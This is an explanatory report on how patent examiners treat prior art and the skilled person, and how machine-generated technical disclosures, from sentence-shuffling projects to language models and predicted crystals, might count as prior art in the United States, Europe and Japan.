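# Machine-Generated Prior Art and the Skilled Person in Patent Examination

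## How prior art and the skilled person decide a patent application

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for twenty years from filing. To qualify, the invention must be new and must not have been obvious to an ordinary worker in the field. Patent examiners test both points against the *prior art*, which is everything available to the public before the application's effective date. The ordinary worker is a legal fiction called the *skilled person*. American lawyers use the term PHOSITA, for "person having ordinary skill in the art", where "art" means a technical field.

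Artificial intelligence bears on both tests. Software can write and publish more technical descriptions than any human staff could, and each one might count as prior art against a later inventor. If engineers and chemists come to use AI routinely, perhaps examiners should assume that the skilled person does too, in which case more inventions would be obvious. To understand why these points matter, one has to know what an examiner does with an application, which the example of a bottle cap can show.

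### A bottle cap at the patent office

Suppose a designer invents a cap for drinking bottles. It screws on, a strap keeps it attached to the bottle's neck, and a rubber disc in the top has a slit that opens when the drinker squeezes the bottle. On 3 March 2025 the designer files a patent application with the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

The application contains a specification, which describes the invention in words and drawings, and a set of claims. The claims define the patent's legal scope, as the Congressional Research Service's *Patent Law* explains. Each *claim* is a numbered sentence that lists the elements of the invention. The designer's first claim covers a bottle cap with (1) a threaded shell, (2) a strap joining the shell to the neck of a bottle, and (3) a rubber disc with a slit that opens under pressure. A rival would infringe the patent by selling a cap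 with all three elements, but generally not by selling one without the strap. A claim that lists fewer elements therefore covers more caps, but it is also more likely to describe one that already exists.

The filing day normally becomes the *effective date*, though an applicant who filed earlier for the same invention, in another country for instance, can often rely on the earlier day. A video of a similar cap that someone posted in February 2025 is prior art. The same video posted on 4 March is not. Patents, articles, products on sale and products in public use all count. In the United States an inventor's own disclosures in the year before filing do not count; in Europe, with narrow exceptions, they do. There is also one oddity. If another inventor had filed an application before 3 March 2025 and the office published it only later, it still counts against the designer, although no member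 of the public could have read it on the day. (In Europe such an application counts only on the question of novelty.)

A printed document must also be *publicly accessible*, meaning that interested people with ordinary skill in the field could have found it with reasonable diligence. A thesis listed in a library's subject catalogue would normally qualify, unlike a drawing in a locked drawer.

The office sends the application to an art unit, a group of examiners who handle one technical area. An examiner there checks for eligible subject matter, novelty, non-obviousness and sufficient disclosure, the four requirements listed in *Patent Law Memo Volume 75* (2025). The examiner starts by interpreting the claim. Under the USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), a section of the manual that examiners follow, the claim's words get their broadest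 reasonable interpretation consistent with the specification, so "strap" may well include a cord. The examiner then searches for prior art, and the search should cover both what the applicant claims and any features in the specification that the applicant might reasonably be expected to claim later.

### One document with all three features

If the search turns up a 2016 camping catalogue that pictures and describes a screw cap with a strap and a slit rubber disc, the claim is not new, because one item of prior art discloses every element of it. This is called *anticipation*. According to the treatise chapter *Chapter §7.02 Anticipation*, a single document must disclose all the elements, arranged as they are in the claim. A catalogue with a strapped cap on page 4 and a different cap with a slit disc on page 9 would not anticipate the claim.

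The document must also meet the requirement of *enablement*, which means that a skilled person who reads it must be able to make what it describes without undue experimentation. For a bottle cap, a decent picture is probably enough. The requirement is harder to meet in chemistry, and *Chapter §7.04 Enablement Standard for Anticipatory Prior Art* gives the example of a document that contains the formula of a new compound but no way of making it. That document does not anticipate a later claim to the compound unless skilled chemists could work out the synthesis themselves.

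The office presumes that a document disclosing all the elements of a claim is operable, so the examiner does not have to prove that the catalogue's cap works. The applicant has to rebut the presumption. A document about a device that fails is still prior art for whatever else it teaches, and an examiner may use it to show obviousness.

### Two documents and a reason to combine them

Suppose there is no such catalogue, and the search instead finds a 2012 patent on a sports bottle with a strap on its screw cap and a 2008 patent on a shampoo bottle with a slit rubber disc in its closure to stop drips. Neither patent anticipates the claim, but together they contain all three elements, so the examiner must ask whether combining them would have been obvious. Outside the United States, this is called the question of *inventive step*.

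American examiners follow a framework from the Supreme Court's decision in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). They determine what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it, and what level of skill is ordinary in the field. They also weigh any objective evidence, such as commercial success, a long-felt need or the failure of other people who tried. For a claim that combines old elements, the USPTO's *Examples of Basic Requirements of a Prima Facie Case of Obviousness* (2024) sets out the findings an examiner must make:

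- the prior art included each element, and the only thing missing was the actual combination;
- a skilled person could have combined the elements by known methods, with each one doing in the combination what it does separately;
- a skilled person would have recognised that the result was predictable.

An examiner usually also needs a reason to combine the references. Here, one reason is that the shampoo patent's disc stops drips, which people dislike when drinking from bottles. The reason need not appear in any document. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a rigid requirement for a written teaching or suggestion, and examiners may now cite market demand or common sense if they explain their reasoning. Prior art from a different trade, such as shampoo, can also be used if it is reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. Lawyers call this *analogous art*.

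The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, has decided similar cases both ways. In *Sundance v. DeMonte* (2008), one document described covers in replaceable segments, for ease of repair, and another described mechanised covers, for ease of opening. The court held that a segmented, mechanised cover was obvious because each feature did the same job as before. In *Crocs v. International Trade Commission* (2010), it held that a foam clog with a foam heel strap was not obvious. Foam clogs and heel straps were already known, but earlier documents discouraged using foam for straps. The court also found more than a predictable result, because friction between the strap and the shoe held the strap in a comfortable place.

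*In re Omeprazole* (2008) shows that the reason to combine can decide a case. The invention was a stomach drug with an extra layer between the pill's core and its outer coating. Such layers were familiar and technically easy to add. But nobody had recognised that the ordinary coating was degrading the drug, so nobody had a reason to add another layer, and the court upheld the claim.

All of this depends on who the skilled person is. For bottle caps, it might be somebody with an engineering degree and a few years' work on moulded packaging. Factors in setting the level of skill include the kinds of problem that arise in the field, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology and the education of active workers. In *KSR*, the Supreme Court described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". Yet examiners presume that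 this person knows all the relevant prior art, which no real packaging engineer does. Machine-generated disclosures would add to what the skilled person is presumed to know, and AI tools might raise the level of ability expected.

### Rejection, amendment and grant

The examiner's first decision rejects the claim as obvious over the sports-bottle patent and the shampoo patent. The designer may argue, or amend the claim, or both. In this case the specification already describes a version in which strap and disc are a single piece of rubber, so that bending the strap back pulls the slit open and lets out pressure before anyone drinks. The designer adds that to the claim. (An applicant may narrow a claim with material from the original specification but may not add new material to the specification afterwards.)

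Neither patent shows the one-piece design. More importantly, the strap now does something that the strap on the sports bottle never did, so the examiner can no longer find that each element merely performs its old function. The specification also meets the enablement requirement, because it teaches a skilled person how to make and use the cap. The examiner finds no better documents, and the office grants the patent. Because of the amendment, this patent does not stop anyone from selling a strapped cap with a separate slit disc. If the designer later argues that the claim covers more than it does, a court can consult the prosecution history, the written record of the exchange with the examiner.

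### Why known and obvious things get no patent

While a patent lasts, prices are higher and other firms cannot build on the invention without permission. These drawbacks are worth accepting for an invention the public would otherwise have lacked or waited a long time for, but not for the cap in the 2016 catalogue, which the public already has.

The argument against patenting obvious things is that the public would soon have had them anyway. Some bottle maker who had received complaints about drips would have tried the slit disc. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *KSR* that once a product exists, design incentives and market forces prompt variations on it, and that a variation a skilled person could predictably carry out probably deserves no patent.

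The legal test differs somewhat from this reason for it. An examiner asks what a skilled person could have done, and had reason to do, on a certain date, not whether anybody would have paid for it. A step may be easy to think of but very expensive to prove in practice, as with many drugs, and refusing a patent for obviousness could then leave the public without the product. If machines make ideas easier to generate while testing and manufacture stay expensive, such cases would become more common.

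### The fifteen questions of April 2024

The USPTO had been hearing about AI and patentability since a 2019 consultation, but it kept the matter out of its general guidance. In a footnote to its February 2024 update on obviousness, it excluded the impact of AI and promised further notices "as warranted". On 30 April, it published its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contained fifteen questions in three groups.

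Questions 1 to 5 concern prior art. The office asked whether the statute presumes a human author, which machine-generated disclosures matter to patentability and how they reach the public, and whether a party who submits a text it knows to be AI-generated must tell the office. It also asked whether such texts should be treated differently, given that they may contain errors and that the human contribution varies. In Question 5, it asked at what volume this material would become an undue barrier to patents or prevent a diligent searcher from finding the relevant documents. The office was worried because examiners presume that the skilled person knows the relevant art, which is a strained presumption for texts that no human has reviewed, and because they presume that a document's contents work, regardless of who or what produced it.

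Questions 6 to 11 concern the skilled person, starting with whether the "person" must be human and how the availability of AI changes the level of skill. Others are how the office would know which tools are in common use in a given field, and whether AI would change what counts as common knowledge or how a skilled person understands the words of a claim. Question 9, the longest, covers each part of the obviousness analysis. If software searches every field at once, the limit to analogous art may stop making sense, and an examiner might cite a heart valve against an application for a bottle cap. If the same model gives different answers on different runs, it is hard to say what result was predictable. Question 10 concerns dates, since a model trained in 2026 has been trained on material that nobody could have read on 3 March 2025. Question 11 concerns enablement, specifically whether AI changes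 how much experimentation is undue.

In the last four questions, the office asked what guidance would help, how else AI affects patentability, whether other countries have laws worth borrowing, and whether Congress should amend the patent statute. It added that the questions did not imply a position and that the notice did not change any practice.

### What the office did afterwards

The USPTO held a public listening session on 25 July 2024, four days before the comment period closed. *Impact of the proliferation of AI on prior art* (2024), the slides from that session, listed evaluating the feedback as the next step. Commenters disagreed about both machine-written prior art and an AI-equipped skilled person. As of spring 2026, the office had issued no guidance on either subject.

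The USPTO had issued a good deal of guidance on other AI subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) describes the guidance of 2024 and 2025 as covering inventions that people make with AI and inventions that are themselves AI technology. In November 2025 the office replaced its rules on inventorship. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), the new rules treat AI as a tool comparable to laboratory equipment and make the test whether a human being conceived the invention. By the following spring the office had not said that the skilled person has AI too, though that might seem to follow if AI is ordinary equipment. The USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources*, its list of current guidance, had entries in April 2026 for practitioners' use of AI, inventorship, eligible subject matter and the disclosure requirements of section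 112, but none for prior art or the skilled person.

The USPTO came closest to an answer at a webinar on 29 April 2026. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of the event, reports that the policy official Stefanos Karmis listed the skilled person "now equipped with AI tools" among the issues the office was monitoring and might issue further guidance on. *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*, by Messinger, a lawyer at another firm, reports that Karmis and the deputy commissioner Barry Schindler confirmed that the office's contracts for its own generative AI tools require a conventional skilled person, not one who uses a wide-ranging AI tool. This is weak evidence of settled policy, because it is a software specification that officials gave in reply to a question, but it does suggest what the office expects of its examiners for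 now.

Without guidance on these subjects, examiners apply the ordinary rules. An examiner who finds a machine-written description of the bottle cap has no instruction to discount it, and may presume that the cap it describes would work. New guidance would have limited effect, because the USPTO states that its obviousness guidelines lack the force of law and, as IPWatchdog points out about the recent AI notices, examination guidance does not bind the courts. An examiner could grant the designer's patent using a conventional skilled person, and a judge could still invalidate it years later if the judge decided that packaging engineers in March 2025 ordinarily worked with AI.

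## How machines produce technical disclosures in bulk

Machines produce technical disclosures by several methods. The crudest ones shuffle sentences from old patents and produce mostly gibberish. Language models can describe a plausible bottle cap and explain how it works. Scientific prediction programs publish predicted crystals, proteins and molecules by the million, usually for reasons unrelated to patents. The methods differ mainly in how much technical knowledge goes into each text, which matters more than the number of texts.

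### Recombining sentences from old patents

The artist Alexander Reben started All Prior Art in 2016, hoping to publish every possible new invention before anybody could patent it. Reben's own account, *All Prior Art*, says the software pulls text from the whole database of issued US patents and published applications and assembles new descriptions from the pieces. The law firm Nutter, in *Computer Generated Prior Art*, gave the rate as about 36,000 ideas a minute. The patent litigator Schneider reported in *Procedurally Generated Prior Art* (2022) that the project had published more than 570 million ideas by March 2022. Generating that many would take about eleven days at Nutter's rate, so computing time hardly limited the project's output.

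Schneider reproduces one text of six sentences. The first describes a wearable device with a battery in its detachable strap. The second is about the memory of a test device, the third about how a computer identifies a software object, and the fourth about treating soil against pests. The last two cover radially offset strips and a way to crimp the edges of a battery case. The title is a string of characters that begins with a time in seconds, equivalent to 20 April 2016. The idea in the first sentence is reasonable but adds little, because the software presumably took it from a patent document that was already prior art. Only the combination of the six sentences is new, and it makes no sense.

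Reben concedes that most of the output is nonsensical, and Nutter called the overwhelming majority "pure gibberish". The argument for publishing it anyway is that millions of texts cost almost nothing, so even a tiny share of valid ones would be worth having. Reben gives no figure for that share.

Damien Riehl, a lawyer, and Mike Bommarito, who co-founded a legal-data company, designed a more orderly version called All the Patents. Their method, described in the project's *How It Works*, is to collect every patent ever filed, split out the claims, and place each claim in a mathematical space where claims with similar meanings lie close together. The last step is to generate every possible combination of claims. The idea grew out of an earlier project, All the Music, which computed more than 400 billion melodies and released them into the public domain.

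Generating every combination is much more feasible for melodies than for inventions. A tune of twelve notes drawn from eight pitches has 8^12 versions, about 69 billion, and a computer can write them all out. If the world's patents contain 100 million claims, which is probably an underestimate, there are about 5 × 10^15 pairs of claims, and publishing them at 36,000 a minute would take roughly 264,000 years. The number of triples is around 10^23. Clustering claims by meaning could pick out pairs that belong together, but the project would then no longer generate every combination.

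### Rewriting one claim thousands of times

A company called Cloem took a narrower approach, starting from claims that a human had written. *Patents in an Era of Infinite Monkeys and Artificial Intelligence* (Hattenbach and Glucoft, 2015) describes how Cloem's software could turn a set of these seed claims into tens of thousands of alternatives by replacing words with related ones, such as narrower terms, names of parts, or opposites. In the bottle-cap claim, "strap" could become "cord" or "chain", "shell" could become "rim", and a slit that opens under pressure could become one that closes under pressure.

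*Methods and systems of handling patent claims* (Lepeltier, 2017), a published US patent application, describes one such method in detail. The software first parses the claim's grammar and marks words or groups of words as slots. It then deletes, inserts, reorders or replaces the text in these slots, taking new words from a thesaurus, the patent's own description or a list supplied by the user. The user can set how far the variants may stray from the original. Each variant gets a timestamp and can get its own web address, so that its owner can later prove when it became public. Lepeltier envisages generating from a hundred to a billion or more variants. With ten choices for each of seven slots, one claim yields ten million versions.

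Because every variant starts from a real invention, more of them stay on a single subject than in Reben's project. Hattenbach and Glucoft still found many of them nonsensical, though others were grammatical and made interesting variations on the original. The bigger weakness was that Cloem produced claims without descriptions. A claim to a cap whose slit closes under pressure, for example, does not explain how to make the cap or why anyone would want it.

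### Asking a language model for improvements

A language model can supply the missing explanation. An engineer could give a model the drawings of a rival's bottle cap and ask for forty complaints that drinkers might have, five remedies for each complaint, and a page on each remedy covering materials, dimensions and moulding steps. A few prompts would then produce 200 disclosures. Each would contain a problem and a reason for the change, which word substitution could produce only by luck. Whether a combination is obvious often depends on that reason.

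Villasenor (2024), in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards*, describes how a company might do this for an entire field. It would train a model on the field's patents, applications, academic papers and product literature, have the model write an enormous database, and publish the lot. Nobody would check whether the database was well organised or even coherent. The company would rely on relevant training data and sheer volume to put something useful in it, and would afterwards run an AI search over its own output to find the best parts. (Villasenor has the company then apply for patents on those parts, within the year that American law allows after an inventor's own disclosure.)

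It is hard to say how much of this output would be usable. Mauricio Uribe, a patent lawyer whom Mehta interviewed for *Prior art problems* (2024), said in May 2024 that much AI work product was nonsensical or had fundamental flaws. Models have improved a great deal since, but the remaining errors are harder to spot. An engineer may need an hour, or a trip to the workshop, to reject a fluent page that specifies the wrong grade of silicone, whereas anyone can see that a paragraph about battery straps and soil pests is worthless.

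Automated publication already happens on a small scale. On 6 February 2026, a user named renich posted *Defensive Disclosures* to Zenodo, a public research archive. The 206-kilobyte package contains technical disclosures "generated to establish Prior Art". An automated process released it, and Zenodo gave it a permanent identifier and a date. It is unclear from the posting whether a language model wrote the texts.

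### Predicted crystals, proteins and molecules

Some of the largest collections come from scientists who were not trying to block patents. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystals are stable. It makes candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, estimates each candidate's energy with a neural network, and checks the promising ones with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation. The team reported 2.2 million new structures and judged about 380,000 of them the most stable, and so the best candidates for synthesis. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. Each entry gives a formula and the positions of the atoms but not how to make the compound, so it may not anticipate a patent claim to that compound.

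Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri, reviewed the GNoME list in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many entries were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. In the same year, Leeman and colleagues re-examined the products of a robotic laboratory that had tried to make predicted materials, and concluded that it had made no new ones. Part of the problem was that prediction programs tend to assign each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In many real crystals, two elements share the same positions at random, so a program can present a known disordered compound as a new ordered one.

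Protein databases raise different doubts. The AlphaFold database, which DeepMind runs with the European Bioinformatics Institute, has offered more than 200 million predicted structures since 2022. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each position. Most of the sequences came from public databases, so those proteins were already known and the AlphaFold database adds only their shapes. Parts of the shapes are also unreliable. When Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) applied AlphaFold to human proteins, it gave confident predictions for 58 per cent of the positions.

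Chemists have produced the largest collections. Ruddigkeit and colleagues (2012) enumerated 166 billion small organic molecules by applying rules about which atoms can bond, without checking whether the molecules could be made or were worth making. Make-on-demand libraries are smaller but more practical. Lyu and colleagues (2019) worked with 170 million molecules, each the expected product of one of 130 well-understood reactions on available ingredients. They screened the library by computer against two proteins and had fewer than 600 compounds made for testing. Almost all the rest remain untested and generally have no known use, but each comes with a plausible route to synthesis, which brings it closer to a usable disclosure than a GNoME crystal. The lawyers Holman, Kenton and Kelly raise the same concern about the lack of a known use for AI-designed drugs, which may come without any experimental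 data.

### The growth in AI-written papers

Ordinary scientific publishing is the other major source of by-products. The best recent figures come from arXiv, a free repository where researchers post papers before peer review. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

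On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a calendar month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before these tools, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope" and dense AI-written ones. Gault also quotes Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors was submitting much of the low-quality work.

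The cap did not bring the total down. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. One month is a short test, but the cap may not do much over a longer period either, since 21,000 people submitting two papers each would almost reach that total.

These counts do not separate AI-written papers from others, and some of the growth is surely good research that AI made faster. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, argues that a scientist with automated experiments can now get from a question to a result in days, and that arXiv has tied the pace of publication to how much time its volunteers have. The growth is also uneven. Gault writes that computer science submissions grew sixfold in two years, whereas Avasthi attributes that rise to the narrower artificial intelligence category. Avasthi's version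 fits the totals better. If all of computer science had grown sixfold while other fields held steady, the totals would imply that it made up only a fifth of arXiv's submissions in 2024, but its actual share was much larger.

Fabricated papers have also been published without disclosing that they were machine-generated. SLW's *Are Fake Papers Prior Art?*, a patent lawyer's article, discusses a Harvard Kennedy School study that found 139 questionable papers on Google Scholar by searching for stock chatbot phrases such as "as of my last knowledge update". The search finds only papers that still contain such phrases, so 139 is a minimum. Many of the papers had already spread to several archives, which makes them difficult to withdraw.

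### What a billion texts would cover

Could a deliberate flood leave nothing to patent? Take a type of product with 20 features and 10 options for each, so that a bottle cap might have ten possible closures, ten possible materials and so on. There are 10^20 combinations. A billion random texts, each describing one complete combination, cover one part in 10^11. At All Prior Art's pace the billion would take under three weeks and the full set about five billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. (One page listing all ten options for every feature would be no substitute, because a document must disclose the elements as the claim arranges them.)

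Generated texts are more likely to match claims with fewer features. A claim that specifies only three of the features will match one text in every thousand, so the same billion texts would match it about a million times. The chance of at least one match is 63 per cent with nine features, about 10 per cent with ten, and 0.1 per cent with twelve. Coherent texts produced in bulk would therefore threaten broad claims first, and an applicant could often avoid a match by adding features, as the bottle-cap designer did.

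If a model discards all but the two most sensible options for each of the 20 features, 2^20 combinations remain, or about a million, and the publisher can write up every one. If the model's two options include a later inventor's choice 90 per cent of the time, independently for each feature, the probability that one of the texts combines all 20 choices is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent. At 99 per cent for each feature, it is 82 per cent. Even 12 per cent is about ten billion times the probability for a billion random texts. The inventions left out contain at least one option the model discarded as less sensible, and are probably less obvious than those included.

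Targeting a competitor also changes the odds, because the rival's current product provides a starting point. 846,631 designs differ from it in at most three of the 20 features, and about 948 million differ in at most five. A billion texts could therefore cover every design within five features of the product, though the same number scattered at random would be nearly useless.

The cost depends on the model. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and a thousand words of English come to roughly 1,300 tokens. In late 2025, list prices for a million tokens of output were about $0.40 for OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano, $10 for GPT-5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A thousand-word disclosure therefore cost about 0.05, 1.3 and 3.3 cents respectively. Each dollar in the price per million tokens adds about 0.13 cents to the cost of a disclosure. The table uses the 1.3-cent figure.

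| Strategy | Texts | Cost of writing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among all options | 1 billion | $13 million | One part in 10^11 of all combinations |
| Two sensible options per feature | 1.05 million | $14,000 | 12% chance of including a given invention, if the model is right 90% of the time on each feature |
| A rival's product with up to three changes | 846,631 | $11,000 | Every such variation |

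These estimates assume that the model writes each text once, without lengthy reasoning. A model that reasons at length first may use ten times as many billable tokens, which would raise the last row to about $110,000. Storage would add little. Villasenor cites a cloud plan from late 2023 that offered 2,040 gigabytes, enough for some 340 million thousand-word texts, for about $460 a month. Human review would cost far more. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spent fifteen minutes on each text, checking the 846,631 variations would cost about $21 million. A publisher who wants volume therefore has a strong reason to skip review, regardless of how that affects the texts' value as prior art.

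### Has anyone cited one?

As of late 2026, no examiner or court appears to have cited a text known to be machine-generated against a patent or patent application. Schneider found that no federal court opinion had cited All Prior Art or its companion project, All the Claims, in their first six years. Robert Hulse, a patent lawyer in California, told Mehta in May 2024 that he had never had an AI-written document cited against an application. SLW's article warns about fake papers but reports no case of one being cited.

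This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because few examinations lead to a court opinion and Hulse was speaking from one lawyer's practice. Michael Borella, whom Mehta also interviewed, observed that people may not know that AI generated a document. An examiner who cites a paper records its title and date, but the file may contain no sign that software wrote it.

Where examiners look also matters. When All Prior Art appeared in 2016, Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told NPR he doubted it would help because the patent office tended to search narrow domains such as published technical journals (*Can Silly Patents Help Fight Frivolous Lawsuits?*, 2016). If that is still roughly right, the first machine-written text to defeat an application is more likely to be an ordinary-looking paper than an entry in a database built for that purpose, and the examiner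 may never find out that a machine wrote it.

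## When a machine-written text counts as prior art

The ordinary tests of public accessibility and enablement apply to machine-written texts. A publisher can easily make a text public, and whether a human wrote it hardly matters for that test. Enablement is the harder test, because perhaps nobody has checked that the described invention works. The United States, Europe and Japan also differ most on enablement.

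### Whether anyone could have found it

American courts require only that someone using reasonable diligence would have found a document, not that anyone did. In *In re Klopfenstein* (2004), the Federal Circuit held that a poster was a printed publication because researchers had displayed it at a conference for two and a half days, with nothing to stop visitors from copying it. In *In re Cronyn* (1989), it held that three student theses were not printed publications. Anyone could have read them, but the card index listed them only by author, so someone who knew the subject but not the student had no sensible way to find them.

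Whether a text on a website counts as prior art also depends on whether people in the field could find it. In *Voter Verified v. Premier Election Solutions* (2012), an article on a specialist website counted as prior art because people in the field knew the site and could search it by subject. In *Acceleration Bay v. Activision* (2018), a report on a university website did not, because visitors could browse only by author or year and the site's search function was unreliable.

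All Prior Art titles its texts with strings of characters, which help a searcher about as little as the card index in *Cronyn* did. If a search engine has indexed the full text, though, a packaging engineer could find an entry by typing "bottle cap" and "slit". The question is harder when the search returns the relevant page among 40,000 near-copies. No court appears to have decided whether such a page is accessible, but reasonable diligence can hardly include reading all 40,000. A publisher who floods an archive may therefore weaken the status of everything in it as prior art.

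The European Patent Office (EPO) requires only that one member of the public, under no duty of secrecy, could have read the document. In decision T 1553/06 (2012), an EPO appeal board held that a web page was public if a search engine would have found it from keywords related to its content and it stayed at its address long enough for somebody to reach it. Japanese law also counts inventions that become available to the public online as prior art.

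It can be harder to establish when a text became public than to show that the public could access it. A timestamp in a title may record when the software generated the text, which could be months before anyone put it online. Public archives such as Zenodo record a publication date, and for ordinary web pages examiners often rely on the Internet Archive's dated copies. Without such evidence, a page that displays an early date is weak prior art.

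A private conversation with a chatbot is generally not prior art. In *AIと特許法*, an article on AI and Japanese patent law, University of Tokyo law professor Maeda (2026) discusses three moments when a model's output might become public: when somebody releases a model capable of producing it, when the model produces it, and when the public learns of it. Maeda favours the last. If release counted, a challenger could prompt an old model years later and argue that it could have given the same answer before the filing date. That claim would be very hard to prove, and the rule might wipe out too many patents. If production counted, a company could store millions of time-stamped outputs that no employee had read and cite one whenever a rival obtained a patent.

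Posting a chatbot conversation on a searchable page makes the ideas in it public. Inventors also take some risk when they type their own inventions into a chatbot. In Europe, disclosing an invention to even one person who is free to repeat it can destroy its novelty, so the chatbot provider's confidentiality terms may matter.

### Whether it needs a human author

The American statute covers anything "described in a printed publication" or "otherwise available to the public", and the European Patent Convention is similarly broad. Neither has a requirement about authorship. In the United States, though, an earlier application that was still secret on the designer's filing date counts only if it names another inventor, and an inventor must be human. The application counts like any other document from the day the office publishes it.

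Japan's statute is harder to apply to machine-written text because its novelty rule refers to "inventions" that were already public, and it defines an invention as a creation of a technical idea using the laws of nature. Some scholars argue that only people have ideas or create things. According to Nakayama (2026), in *AIと特許法をめぐる9つの論点*, a survey of nine disputed issues in AI and patent law, this makes little practical difference, because scholars who read "invention" broadly can count a machine's output as prior art directly, while those who read it narrowly can still argue that nobody should get a monopoly on something the public is already free to use.

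Nakayama also cites an older argument about DDT. Suppose that people know DDT kills insects and somebody applies for a patent on an insecticide containing it. The known fact is a law of nature and not an invention, but it would be odd to ignore it when asking whether the insecticide was obvious. (Maeda replied at a seminar that one could simply cite DDT itself as the known invention and treat its effect on insects as common knowledge.)

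The most systematic search for special rules on machine-written prior art is in the Japan Patent Office's *AI発明の保護に関する調査研究報告書* (March 2026), a study of AI inventions carried out by Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting. The researchers checked Japan, the United States, the EPO, Germany, China and South Korea for any statute, examination guideline or case that addressed whether AI output could be prior art and on what conditions. They found none.

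They also interviewed eleven companies and research bodies between June and September 2025: four in electrical goods and IT, two carmakers, two drug companies, and one each in electronic devices, chemicals and research. In January and February 2026 they interviewed five legal experts. Nobody in either group wanted to exclude a text merely because AI had produced it. Most of the companies thought it should count if its technical content was sound, and some pointed out that an applicant can challenge the content when it isn't.

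Many of the companies did fear that examiners would reject good applications over unclear or false AI text, and that searching the growing mass of documents would cost more. Most nevertheless thought that the existing enablement requirement could deal with such text. They also distinguished between fields, since an engineer can often tell from a document whether a machine would work, while a chemist may have to try the reaction.

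Eleven interviews are too few to establish what Japanese industry thinks. The researchers chose organisations that probably used AI, favouring those that filed many patents or depended heavily on them, so small inventors with little money for experiments were not represented. Maeda and Nakayama were among the five experts interviewed, so their published articles do not independently confirm what the experts said. The agreement is still informative, because drug and chemical companies would have gained the most from excluding machine-written texts, and they did not ask for it.

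### The American presumption that a document works

Section 2121 of the USPTO's examination manual presumes that a cited document is enabling, meaning that a skilled person could use it to make what it describes, and leaves the applicant to rebut this. The presumption is older than language models. In *Amgen v. Hoechst Marion Roussel* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that courts should presume an earlier patent to be enabling, both for what it claims and for what it merely describes. *In re Antor Media* (2012) extended the presumption to other publications that an examiner cites. The court reasoned that examiners have no laboratories and cannot test every document, whereas an applicant usually knows the field and can run an experiment.

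That division of labour made sense when most authors of technical documents believed what they wrote. It works less well when a model invents a synthesis, including a reaction temperature and a yield of 74 per cent. The applicant would have to follow the recipe, fail, and submit a sworn account of the failure, or find an expert who can explain why it could never work. The applicant might spend, say, $10,000 on this, while the publisher may have spent about a cent on the page.

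The presumption is also hard to rebut because the Federal Circuit requires little proof from prior art. Nobody need have made the thing described (*In re Donohue*, 1985), and a document that describes a drug treatment need not show that it works on patients (*Rasmusson v. SmithKline Beecham*, 2005). The closest precedent for a machine-generated list may be *In re Gleave* (2009), where an earlier document listed every stretch of fifteen DNA letters in a particular gene, more than 1,400 in all. The document did not identify which sequences would be useful, but chemists could make any short DNA strand to order, and the court held that the list anticipated a later claim covering some of those sequences.

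The court took a similar approach in *Agilent v. Synthego* (2025), which concerned chemically modified guide RNAs, the molecules that steer the CRISPR gene-editing system to its target. Agilent argued that an earlier application did not enable its invention because the application proposed many modifications with little evidence that they worked. The Federal Circuit upheld the decision against Agilent's patents. It explained that applicants must enable everything they claim to get a patent, but that prior art has to meet a lower standard of enablement. A broad, mostly untested document can therefore count as prior art even if it does not enable enough to support a patent of the same breadth.

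If the applicant proves that a document is not enabling, the document no longer anticipates the claim, but under section 2121.01 of the manual it can still count towards obviousness. A machine-written page that specifies the wrong silicone for a bottle cap might give a designer the idea of moulding the strap and disc as one piece.

In *Raytheon v. General Electric* (2021), General Electric challenged a jet-engine patent using a 1987 NASA paper about engines built from advanced composite materials that did not yet exist. The Federal Circuit held that the paper could not by itself make the claimed engine obvious, because no evidence showed that a skilled person could have built it. Anyone who relies on a single speculative document must show that it enables the invention, or provide other evidence that a skilled person could have made it. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot's description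 of an engine made from an alloy that does not exist.

### What Europe and Japan ask of the document

The EPO's examination guidelines (part G-IV, 2) are stricter about obviousness. According to the Japan Patent Office's summary, they require that a skilled person using common general knowledge be able to reproduce what the document discloses, whether the examiner cites it against novelty or inventive step. An unworkable recipe should therefore not count as prior art for either purpose.

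In decision G 1/23 (2025), the EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal relaxed the reproducibility requirement for products on the market. The case involved a commercial polymer used in solar panels. Its maker had not revealed exactly how to produce it, and competitors could not copy it. The board held that the polymer and the published technical information about it were still prior art, since people could buy and examine the polymer. The decision probably doesn't make it much easier for machine-written texts to count as prior art, because nobody can buy a compound that exists only as a prediction.

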